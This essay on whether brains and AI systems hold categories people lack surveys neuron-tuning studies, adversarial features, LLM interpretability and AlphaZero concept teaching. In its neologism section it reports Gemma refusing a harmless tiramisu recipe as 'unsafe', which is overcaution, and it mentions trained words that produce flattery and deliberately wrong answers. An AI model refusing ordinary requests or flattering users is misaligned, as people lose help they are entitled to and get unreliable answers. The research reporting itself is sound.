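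Researchers can still use a matching structure to predict responses to things they haven't yet tested. Suppose two familiar stimuli lead an agent to turn 10 degrees and 30 degrees, and its network's response to a new stimulus lies halfway between its responses to those two. If the agent steers in proportion to the dimension along which these responses differ, it should turn about 20 degrees. Researchers can check this without naming the property that the three stimuli share.

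## Do animal brains and trained networks sort the world in ways people do not?

A grouping that no word describes may only lack a name, like the undetected disease in Cappelen and Dever's data-mining example. The claim that no human category fits the grouping is much stronger. To support it, researchers would have to show that the system relies on the grouping, and that their failure to describe it wasn't just a result of choosing poor examples or looking at the wrong part of the system.

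### Stimuli that people choose

Neuroscientists often take a cell to represent the features that make it fire most vigorously and selectively. To find those features, they show an animal various stimuli and look for correlations with the cell's responses. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, explains why this method leaves several candidates for what is represented. A photograph of a landscape on a computer screen strongly activates V1, the first visual area of the cortex. On that evidence alone, V1 might detect images on screens, scenes, complex patterns or simple edges. Researchers narrow the list by breaking the stimulus into parts, and they use what they already know to choose which parts to test.

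The dispute over the fusiform face area shows how the choice of stimuli affects what a brain region appears to represent. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues named the region in 1997 because it responded more to faces than to other objects. Isabel Gauthier and colleagues then found that it also responded when car experts looked at cars and birdwatchers at birds, and proposed that it serves expert recognition of any kind. Other researchers could tell from its activity whether a person was looking at cats, scissors or chairs. "Faces" and "things the viewer is an expert on" are both human categories, and researchers who compare responses to faces and cars can only choose between categories that somebody has proposed.

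A statistical model can include many features and estimate how much each contributes to a cell's activity. Poldrack describes a study in which the dopamine neurons of mice in a virtual maze responded to far more aspects of the task than earlier theories had predicted. But he notes that such a model can only identify features its designers included. The cell may actually respond to a different feature that correlates with those.

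Correlation also doesn't settle whether a state represents what triggers a response or what makes the response useful, a question that arose with the toad. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, give the example of animals that flee from a dark, looming shape. The neural activity behind the response correlates with a pattern of light, but most people would say it represents danger.

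Experimenters cannot avoid the problem by testing every possible picture. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, can take 2^10,000 forms, or about 10^3,010, and an experimenter has time to show an animal a few thousand. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, write that researchers have traditionally found effective stimuli through a combination of intuition, earlier studies and luck. Simple shapes that vary in a few measurable ways are no more neutral, because they build in strong assumptions about what cells respond to (Ding and colleagues, 2022). If every picture in a set shows a face, a hand or a house, one of these will produce the strongest response, and the cell may be named after it even if something outside the set would have produced a stronger one.

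### Images made to suit the cell

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used simulated evolution to find images that made a cell fire more. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual region, in six macaques. A network trained on more than a million photographs generated each image from a list of 4,096 numbers. Each experiment began with 40 random grey textures. The monkey saw each image for a tenth of a second, and a program scored it by how much the cell's firing increased. The program kept the ten best lists, made 30 new ones by combining and randomly altering the earlier ones, and repeated the process for up to 250 generations.

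The team first tried the method on an artificial image classifier, where they could check the answers. For units in the first layer, the search recovered the patterns that mathematically must produce the strongest response. In the monkeys, neural responses to the evolving images changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, with average gains of 25 to 84 spikes a second, depending on the animal. The team also showed natural reference images during each search. Responses to the best evolved image and the best reference image differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the evolved image produced the stronger response in 24 of them.

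Some of the evolved images looked familiar. Three searches with the same cell on different days all produced a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Of the 2,550 photographs tested, five of the ten that this cell responded to most showed a monkey's head and torso. Another search produced something like a person in a protective mask and gown, which one of the monkeys' carers wore every day. Other images, such as a small black square or something black with orange below it, matched no obvious category.

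The image that a cell responds to most strongly is only one member of a category, so it doesn't show what the members have in common. To find out more, Ponce and colleagues used an artificial network to choose photographs that varied in their similarity to an evolved image, and showed them to the same cells. The most similar photographs produced stronger responses than the others. In one monkey, whose cells mostly responded best to pictures of places, the closest matches to the evolved images included espresso makers, whiskey jugs and a fish called the rock beauty. People have no label for this group, but the team could describe it briefly because all the pictures contain long contours.

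Some human influence remains in the method, because the generating network learned from photographs that people took and collected. It is also unclear whether each cell has a single best image, since repeated searches with the same cell gave images that shared some features and differed in others.

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, studied the primary visual cortex (V1) of five mice. On the first day they showed each mouse about 5,000 photographs of natural scenes and recorded from more than 2,000 cells. Overnight they trained an artificial network to predict the responses, chose 150 cells that it predicted fairly well, and adjusted an image for each until the predicted response was as strong as possible. On the following days they showed the mice these images and recorded from the same cells. The predicted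 and actual responses had an average correlation of 0.68.

According to the standard account, V1 cells respond best to a Gabor patch, a few parallel stripes that fade out towards the edges. The images made for the mouse cells instead contained sharp corners, checkerboards, irregular dotted textures and curved strokes. In one mouse, 131 of the 150 cells responded more to their own image than to the best Gabor patch, 93 of them significantly more. Only two cells responded significantly more to the Gabor patch.

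Walker and colleagues then searched 5,000 new photographs for the patches that should excite each cell most. The best patches closely resembled the artificial images, so the patterns that excite these cells most are common in natural scenes. Most patches had little effect, and on average only about two in 5,000 produced more than three-quarters of the response to the artificial image. The scientific category "oriented edge" fitted these cells badly, but people had little trouble describing the patterns that fitted better.

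### One cell, several unrelated things

A single cell in a monkey's visual cortex may respond strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) consider two explanations. The cell might represent several unrelated things, or it might respond to a small feature that the pictures share and people overlook because they see whole objects.

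Researchers ran two image searches at once for the same recording site, one using a generator that tends to produce textures and the other using one that produces realistic objects. At one site in the posterior inferior temporal cortex, the first search produced a brown curved surface and the second produced a bird standing on grass. The site responded about equally to both images, and the curve of the surface resembled the edge of the bird's neck.

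Across the experiments, the parts of the two images that best predicted the response tended to be in similar places, with a median correlation of 0.13 for pairs from the same site and 0.004 for pairs from different sites. The images were also slightly more alike for the same site, with an average similarity score of 0.414, compared with 0.397 for different sites. Wang and Ponce conclude that the cells respond to local features. The results support this, but the differences are small, so shared features may explain only part of what such a cell responds to. The responses also changed over time. In the posterior region, textures produced more firing between 50 and 90 milliseconds after an image appeared, while objects produced more from about 110 milliseconds, so one label for the whole response may be too simple.

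Brain cells named for a human category sometimes respond to something other than that category. *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024) describes earlier work in which a model trained only on the responses of macaque "face cells" to non-face images could predict how those cells would respond to faces. This suggests that the cells respond to visual features that are more common in faces than in other objects, rather than to faces as such. The paper's own recordings show the same for cells that respond to bodies.

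A single cell may also seem odd because it is being studied alone. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) analysed responses from 449 sites in macaque cortex to 1,379 images and found that patterns of activity across many sites were easier to interpret than individual sites. As in Hintze and colleagues' evolved networks, a group of units may together represent the familiar category.

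These experiments show what makes cells fire while a monkey or mouse looks at a screen. They don't show what the animal uses the firing for, so they can't establish that it sorts anything by corners or long contours. Some evidence also suggests that monkeys' broader categories resemble ours. Poldrack cites a study that used representational similarity analysis to compare human and macaque inferior temporal cortex. In both species, the responses separated living from non-living things, with smaller groups such as faces and body parts within these categories.

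### Patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers provide a stronger candidate for a category that no human concept fits. Tiny changes to a picture's pixels, which people hardly notice, can make a network classify a dog as a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that these changes affect patterns that help predict what a photograph shows, whereas many researchers had regarded the errors as a malfunction.

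They defined such patterns for a task with two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* assigns a number to each image *x*, and it is useful if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0

where E is the average over all images. This means that *f* tends to have the same sign as the correct label. The feature is robust if the average stays positive even when an adversary makes the most damaging small change, δ, to each image:

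E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0

The patterns in question pass the first test and fail the second.

To show that networks learn from them, the team took a standard set of small pictures in ten classes and altered each one very slightly so that a trained network put it in a different, randomly chosen class. They then labelled each picture with that class. To a person, the pictures looked almost unchanged and most of the labels were wrong. A new network trained on this set classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a second version, the team gave all the pictures of one class the same wrong label, so that every dog might be labelled as a frog. A network that relied on what people see would then have called real dogs frogs. The network trained on this version still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, so it must have learned from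 the slight alterations.

The network's rule for "dog" therefore differs from ours, even though the two agree on most photographs. If people enlarge the alterations enough to see them, they usually find something like noise. Whether the network represents something unfamiliar depends on the theory of representation. Training rewarded it for giving the human label, so on a theory like Millikan's, a unit that responds to such a pattern might represent dogs, whereas on a theory like Neander's it would represent the pattern.

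In a 2020 article, *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Cameron Buckner asked whether these patterns are real properties of things or artefacts of how networks process images. Predictive success doesn't settle the question, because artefacts can also be informative. A lens flare, for example, comes from light scattering inside a camera, but we can use it to work out where the sun was. It would help to know whether systems that work in different ways find the same patterns.

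Later results are mixed. Preetum Nakkiran replied to the 2019 paper by constructing alterations that fooled a network. A new network trained on them learned nothing useful, so at least some adversarial changes only exploit flaws in the network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues found that the patterns were much less useful to networks that learned without labels. This suggests that the patterns depend on the training method, as an artefact would.

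People apparently have some sensitivity to these patterns without being able to say what they are responding to. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues reported in 2023 that people shown two slightly altered versions of a picture and asked which looked more like a cat chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance.

### Labels that a program writes

Large language models have too many units for people to label by hand, so researchers use other language models to do it. In 2023, OpenAI gave GPT-4 passages of text together with the activity of a unit in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and had it write a short description of what the unit responded to. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the unit's activity on each word of new passages. OpenAI scored the description by how well the predicted activity correlated with the real activity.

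Only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 units, about 0.3%, had a description that scored 0.8 or more. Descriptions that people wrote also scored poorly. More recent work usually labels features instead of single units, and often finds them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a few patterns at a time, chosen from a large stock. These features tend to be easier to label, but many still get poor descriptions.

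A unit can score low even when a human category fits, because the program may have missed an obvious description or the unit may respond to several familiar things. Suppose a unit is fully active on 10% of words, half of them French and half of them numbers, and silent otherwise. The label "French words" would predict its activity with a correlation of about 0.69, although it misses half of what the unit responds to. "French words or numbers" would score 1. A unit might also have a consistent effect on the model's output that is hard to see in the text that activates it. A persistently low score would suggest unfamiliar content only after researchers had ruled out such explanations.

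High scores can mislead too. In 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues examined OpenAI's most confident descriptions of units and found high error rates and little evidence that the units had the causal role the descriptions implied. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The labels for the resulting features scored about as well as labels for features from trained models. A high-scoring label may therefore describe a pattern in the text that would show up in almost any network.

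A label may also discourage people from looking further. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit in a language model whose activity correlated with whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, warn that the name makes it easy to assume the unit tracks what people mean by sentiment. They start from the premise that human and machine concepts differ, so they don't offer the neuron as proof of it. But their warning applies even if the premise is false, because a unit's activity can correlate well with sentiment while following a different rule.

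### What a model can and cannot put into words

A different approach is to ask which of its states a language model could report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method that they call the Jacobian lens and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model processes text in layers and produces it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If *h* is the activity at one layer and *h*_final is the activity at the last layer, from which the model produces its next token, the lens uses

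*J* = E[∂*h*_final / ∂*h*]

The derivative measures how a small change in *h* would alter the final activity at the same point in the text or later. E is the average over many positions in a thousand prompts. Multiplying *h* by *J* and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activity generally makes the model more likely to produce.

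These words can reveal steps that never appear in the output. When the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the readout. The researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The part of the model's activity that the lens can express never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in that activity, but it mattered most for what the model reported. Researchers split the model's representations of various concepts into the part the lens could express and the remainder. When they swapped the expressible part for that of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple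 facts when researchers prevented it from using the expressible part, but it lost more complex abilities.

The other 90% includes things people have categories for. In one experiment, the model continued passages with lines of roughly equal length. It started new lines in about the right places, so it must have kept track of the number of characters. But no numbers appeared in the readout, and replacing any expressible count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65. In the first task, the model used a character count, an ordinary human category, without putting it in a form it could report. Gurnee and colleagues also report that the features outside the expressible part mostly concern low-level grammar and bookkeeping, which people can describe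 even if the model doesn't.

A readout full of ordinary words doesn't show that a state has ordinary content, because the lens can't distinguish a word that expresses the content from one that merely comes closest to it. The basic lens can only return single tokens from the model's vocabulary, though Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases. After the model read the word "shark", the readout included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". A state that grouped things in a way no person would recognise could produce much the same list as one that meant something like "the sea", since it might also raise the scores of those words.

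### Do capable systems end up with the same categories?

If capable systems come to represent the world in the same way, unfamiliar categories should become rarer as networks improve. Minyoung Huh and colleagues first proposed this convergence as a general hypothesis in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They argued that fewer representations suit a network that has to do many tasks, that larger networks are more likely to find one of these, and that networks tend towards simple solutions.

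Huh and colleagues tested this by taking a set of items and finding each item's nearest neighbours in two networks. The score was the average share of neighbours that the networks had in common. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones were more alike. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models when one processed captions and the other processed the matching pictures. But the highest scores between language and vision models were only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this showed strong alignment or large remaining differences.

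Poldrack gives a good reason to expect brains and networks to share some structure. A greyscale photograph of his cat, 1,434 by 1,076 pixels with 256 possible shades each, is one of 256^1,542,984 possible images. No system could learn a separate response to each, so any system that recognises cats must exploit regularities in the physical world. This doesn't show that brains and networks will exploit the same regularities, and Ilyas and colleagues' experiment suggests that a photograph contains predictive patterns that people hardly use.

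A 2025 test supported the hypothesis for text. Rishi Jha and colleagues took pairs of models that turn passages into long lists of numbers, and trained a program to translate one model's lists into the other's without seeing any passage in both forms. The translations scored up to 0.92 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction, so the models must arrange passages in much the same way. But the models had all learned from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up human categories from that text rather than directly from the world.

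In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that common scores of similarity between networks tend to rise as the networks get larger, even when they have no more in common. When the researchers corrected for this by comparing each score with the score expected by chance, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but the similarity in which items are close neighbours remained. Two networks may therefore both place wolves close to dogs but draw the boundary of the dog category differently.

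Wang and Ponce found that the best textures and the best objects produced equally strong responses in monkeys' posterior inferior temporal cortex. In the artificial vision networks they tested, textures produced stronger responses than objects at every layer, even the last one, whose units stand for kinds of object. This shows that a network can learn to name objects without responding to images as a monkey's visual cortex does. It doesn't refute a claim about what happens as networks become more capable, because these networks are not the most capable available.

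Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between people and machines to widen. They argue that people will remain unable to reason about adversarial examples, and that a system that surpasses us must know things we don't. They offer no measurements for this. Better performance also doesn't always require different categories, since a calculator outperforms us using numbers we understand. A better test would use a system that learned without human examples or labels. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and researchers have looked inside it for concepts that grandmasters lack.

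## Can people learn or name a category that is not theirs?

To translate a word, we need a word or phrase of our own with the same content, so if a machine or an animal has a category that matches none of ours, we have nothing to translate it into. Cappelen and Dever doubt that an interpreter who observes enough behaviour can always produce some translation, as followers of Quine and Davidson might reply. An interpreter might watch a system sort objects in an obviously intelligent way and still find that no human category sorts them as it does. This kind of interpretation also relies on the speaker's beliefs and desires, and a data-mining program may have neither.

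Cappelen and Dever suggest two things people can do instead. Bridging means finding a human content that can stand in for the unfamiliar one. Integration means making the unfamiliar content part of our own language.

### Finding a human stand-in

Sometimes a similar content is good enough. The philosopher Gottlob Frege thought it unlikely that two people attach exactly the same sense to a name, but they can still use it to communicate. Contents can also overlap, as when a description of a painting captures some of what the painting shows. Or a machine's contents might be coarser than ours, so that one of them corresponds to several of ours.

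Bridging is harder when there is no obvious similarity or overlap. Cappelen and Dever take their examples from philosophers' disagreements about content. "Ouch" expresses pain without stating anything true or false, so no statement translates it. But "I am in pain" reports what "ouch" expresses, and someone who treats every "ouch" as that report will understand most of what matters. On David Lewis's view, the content of "I am hungry" is the property of being hungry, which speakers ascribe to themselves. A property by itself isn't true or false, but we can match it with the claim that the speaker is hungry.

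In both examples, we find the match by asking what the content does, such as helping to explain someone's actions. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that our idea of what contents do comes from human beings. We would need a more general account before we could use it to find matches for a machine's contents.

"Food" and "elongated thing moving lengthwise" can both help people understand what the toad's prey detector represents, but each will mislead someone who uses it for the wrong purpose. For example, someone who used "food" to predict a toad's behavior would wrongly expect it to ignore cardboard.

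### A word for whatever the machine picks out

Suppose a machine flashes a red light at certain objects, and nobody can see what they have in common. It seems we could simply introduce a word, "gloobish", for these objects. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways of doing this. In semantic deference, the machine is part of what the word means, so calling something gloobish means saying that it has whatever feature the red light signals. In metasemantic deference, the machine determines the word's meaning but is not part of it, so if the machine is picking out a property P, "gloobish" means P.

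The two words apply to the same things today, but they have different intensions, which matters if the machine changes. Suppose an engineer rewires it tomorrow so that the light flashes at ducks. Ducks would then be gloobish under semantic deference. Under metasemantic deference, a duck without P would not be gloobish, and the flash would be a mistake.

Semantic deference is too easy because it requires no learning. Cappelen and Dever define "iliadic" as meaning whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek. Someone who knows no Greek can now use "iliadic", but could have done as much by quoting the Greek. Cappelen and Dever call this "thin arms-length access" to the content. Similarly, people who use "gloobish" in the first sense still have to look at the light every time.

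Metasemantic deference would give us the content itself, and people seem to defer to one another this way. In Hilary Putnam's example, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still uses "elm" to mean elms, because other speakers can tell them apart. Cappelen and Dever are less sure that we can defer to a machine. Deferring to someone may involve respecting their knowledge, and a machine may not have knowledge as we understand it. Deference may also fix meanings only within human languages. Whether we could acquire the content in another way, such as by interacting with the machine for long enough, depends on what gives the machine's states their content.

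In Putnam's example, the speaker means elms by "elm" but would not recognise one. Similarly, people who acquired the word "gloobish" through metasemantic deference could talk about the property P and still be unable to find an example of it. Learning the category would also require the ability to recognise examples, which experiments can test.

### Looking for new concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without training on human games and became much stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could still accurately predict many human chess concepts from its network's activity. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

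Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning information that helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant. For example, someone who has learned the concept of a beak can use it to identify the beaks of birds. The researchers represent a concept in the network as a vector *v*, a list with one number for each unit in a layer. To score a chess position for the concept, they multiply each unit's activity by its number and add up the results. This gives *v* · *z*, where *z* is the layer's activity. The method assumes that the network encodes concepts linearly, and they acknowledge that it may miss concepts encoded in other ways.

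AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations and estimating how good each one is. Schut and colleagues used this process to find such vectors without human labels. For a given position, they took the continuation AlphaZero judged best and several it judged worse, then looked for a vector that scored the best one higher at every step. If the point of a plan was to prevent something, they looked for a vector that scored the best one lower instead. Of the vectors that qualified, they chose the one whose numbers had the smallest total of absolute values, which tends to make most of the numbers zero.

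The researchers focused on positions where an earlier version of AlphaZero and a stronger one from later in training disagreed about the best move. This gave them many candidates, but some were familiar ideas or applied to only a single position.

They next checked whether each concept could be taught. For every candidate, they collected positions, called prototypes, that met the same condition. For the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. This requirement eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. It improved more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the prototypes had taught it something that general training on those games did not.

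The remaining test was for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed AlphaZero's own games and games by grandmasters through the network, and found the main directions in which the activity varied for each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept's vector by combining *k* of these directions:

novelty = min ‖*v* − Σ *βᵢhᵢ*‖² − min ‖*v* − Σ *γᵢaᵢ*‖²

Here the *h*s are directions from the human games, the *a*s are directions from AlphaZero's games, and the *β*s and *γ*s are the weights that give the closest match. A positive result means AlphaZero's games account for the concept better. They kept a concept only if the result was positive for every *k* they tried, which eliminated another 27.1%.

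The novelty test is weaker evidence than its name suggests. In one of the layers searched, activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, a difference of about 5%. Grandmasters may also know a concept that is rare in their games. They might avoid it because it is too hard to carry out with the clock running.

### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they tried to find the right continuation without help. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations. In the third, they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to, and the concepts had no names. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

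| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's play | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal to g5, where Black can attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to e3. The detour tempts Black to push the pawn to h6, which weakens the black king, though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better, a sacrifice that would lose the game without the pawn on h6. The grandmaster who worked on this concept solved none of the four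 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's play and two of four afterwards.

Another puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues say it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. To find out, they calculated how the concept relates to concepts that people have labelled, and found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. In Cappelen and Dever's terms, this comparison is an attempt at bridging, and teaching the grandmasters with puzzles is an attempt at integration.

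Schut and colleagues describe the results as a proof of concept because the sample is small. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. The usual calculation gives at least 0.3 for thirteen whole-number changes, of which eight are gains and two are losses. The average gain would be less than three standard errors from zero.

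The grandmasters may also have learned something more general from AlphaZero's solutions, which is to look harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think that players of this strength are less susceptible to it, since they routinely search for moves that aren't obvious. The researchers compared their artificial student with one trained on random positions, but made no such comparison for the grandmasters. They could have settled the matter by teaching a grandmaster one concept and testing him on puzzles for both that concept and another. If he improved equally on both, he hadn't learned a particular category.

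Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) concluded in their preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The study can't support such a general conclusion, because they tested only concepts that another network had learned from examples, and only on four of the best players in the world.

### The case for new words

The grandmasters never had a name for what they were learning. Hewitt and colleagues argue in their position paper that people need neologisms for machine concepts to discuss and use them. Chess players analyse each other's games with words like "fork" and "pin", and without them would have to describe each pattern from scratch. Words that stay in use also tend to be specific enough to be informative but general enough to reuse, like "doomscroll". A new word also doesn't suggest, as "sentiment" did for OpenAI's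 neuron, that we already know what the machine's category is.

Hewitt and colleagues answer several objections besides the one that better machines will come to share our concepts anyway. One is that we already have all the words we need, because we can describe anything by combining them. They accept that a description may be possible for any concept, but reply that a long one is awkward to reuse and hard to combine with other words, as we do with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good reason to coin words, but it doesn't support the title of their paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, because people can still understand an awkward description.

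Some researchers hope to understand a network without words for its unfamiliar categories, by mapping every part and its function. Hewitt and colleagues reply that biologists have mapped all the connections in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand it well. Nobody would explain a network by its atoms, so even researchers who want explanations to be as detailed as possible have to leave something out.

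Hewitt and colleagues recognise that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people can best learn what is just beyond their present abilities. A name for a concept far beyond people's abilities would be no more useful to them than "iliadic".

### Teaching a new word to a language model

Their method adds the word to a language model's vocabulary. A model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers called an embedding, which it uses as input. The researchers add an embedding for the new word and write prompts that use it, such as "Give me a ___ answer", each paired with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training makes the preferred answers more likely by adjusting only the new embedding, so the model behaves exactly as it did before when the word isn't used.

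In one experiment, researchers trained a new word for the human idea of variety. They asked Google's Gemma model to guess a randomly chosen number from 1 to 9. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having found the number. Adding the new word to the prompt made its guesses vary much more.

In another experiment, the concept came from the model. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Asked for an "extremely" good answer in this sense, Gemma wrote effusively and gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when asked for an "extremely not" good one. Asked for a tiramisu recipe of the second kind, it refused, writing that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes.

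The new embedding changes what the model does with the word, but it doesn't by itself teach people anything about the category. Someone who reads that a word means "what Gemma scores highly" has only the first kind of "gloobish". To learn more, they have to study the answers the word produces, much as the grandmasters studied puzzles, or ask the model what the word means.

### What does "lack" mean?

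In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (October 2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a new word to make a small Gemma model answer in a single sentence, then asked the model for ten synonyms of the word. The list included "lack", which seemed wrong, but asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same request reduced the median from 37 sentences to 4.

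Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that seems unrelated to people but has a similar effect on models. But they don't report asking people for "a lack answer", and some people might also reply briefly, taking it to mean an answer that lacks something. The synonym was also rough, achieving only about 65% of the reduction in length seen in the training examples.

They tested such glosses more systematically by replacing the new word in a prompt with the model's own synonyms or descriptions. The table shows how far each replacement moved the model's answers from its usual ones (0%) toward the training examples (100%).

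| Aim of the training | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

For the word trained to produce long answers, the model offered "detailed". Any person would accept that gloss, but asking for a detailed answer didn't make the answers longer. For the word trained to produce wrong answers, it offered "tiny", which makes little sense but had some effect. So people can't judge a gloss by whether it sounds right. The longer descriptions usually worked better, but they weren't entirely the model's own, because a more powerful model summarised its replies to twelve questions about each word.

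A description may work even though it describes a different category. The training examples for the "wrong answers" word were deliberately incorrect answers. The description included an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. Such a reply is incorrect, which may be why the description scored 127%. But someone who relied on the description would expect gibberish, whereas the training examples had plausible mistakes.

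*Prompt Waywardness* (2021) had already shown that translating such lists of numbers into words can mislead. Its researchers trained numerical prompts to make a model do a task, then translated each prompt into the nearest ordinary words. They could find prompts that did the task almost as well as the best ones, but whose nearest words described a different or even contradictory task.

### Later tests

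The table covers only familiar categories, so it shows how well a model can learn ours. Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. People can define this category, but they can't recognise its members without using Gemini. When the prompt used this word, 67% of Gemma's answers belonged to the category, compared with 28% when the prompt gave examples instead.

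However, Gemma may have learned something simpler. When the prompt used only a word trained for short answers, 72% of the answers belonged to the category "probable for Gemini". Hewitt and colleagues point out that the model doesn't always give a short answer when asked for a probable one, and that it seldom did so when they also asked for numbers. But only 24% of the answers to those combined requests were more probable than the reference. The results therefore give little reason to think that the model learned "probable for Gemini" as a category distinct from "short".

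Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, tried the method on another model, Mistral 7B. A new word for short answers reduced the average length from 303 words to 53, close to the 41 words in the training examples. A new word for answers suited to children achieved 69% of the intended change, compared with 86% for an ordinary English instruction. When they used both words together, the figure for children's answers fell to 23%. This counts against the claim that new words combine freely, though Hewitt and colleagues had more success with combinations.

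When Park and colleagues asked what the children's word meant, Mistral sometimes produced words that don't exist, such as "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It defined "Poornessily" as making things simple and easy to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that these were attempts to produce the new word itself, which had hardly ever appeared in an answer. If so, they are not evidence that the model was naming a concept of its own.

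A model can also learn a word from definitions instead of examples. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained a new word on 20 paragraphs defining "hallucinations", the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes make. They asked a small Llama model 1,000 factual questions. Telling it not to generate what the word stood for reduced false answers from 28.7% to 21.9%, and telling it to do so increased them to 31.2%. But the first instruction also reduced correct answers from 25.1% to 17.6%, because the model declined to answer more often. The share of correct answers among the questions it did answer fell slightly. The word changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction, but it didn't help the model separate its false answers from its correct ones.

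### What would count as having learned the category?

We can ask whether people classify new cases as the system does, whether they can predict its behaviour, and whether they understand the principle behind its category. Someone may do one of these without the others.

The most direct test is whether people and the machine agree on where a concept applies. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a machine concept as a property whose value for any input is a function of the machine. It proposes showing people new inputs, asking them whether the concept applies, and comparing their answers with the machine's. For AlphaZero, a grandmaster would say whether a new position belonged to "superhuman chess concept 23". The grandmasters in the study instead looked for the best move, which they might have found for reasons unrelated to the concept.

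The test cases have to be well chosen. People who had learned "animal with kidneys" would give the same answers as a machine whose category was "animal with a heart" unless the test included invented animals with only one of the two organs.

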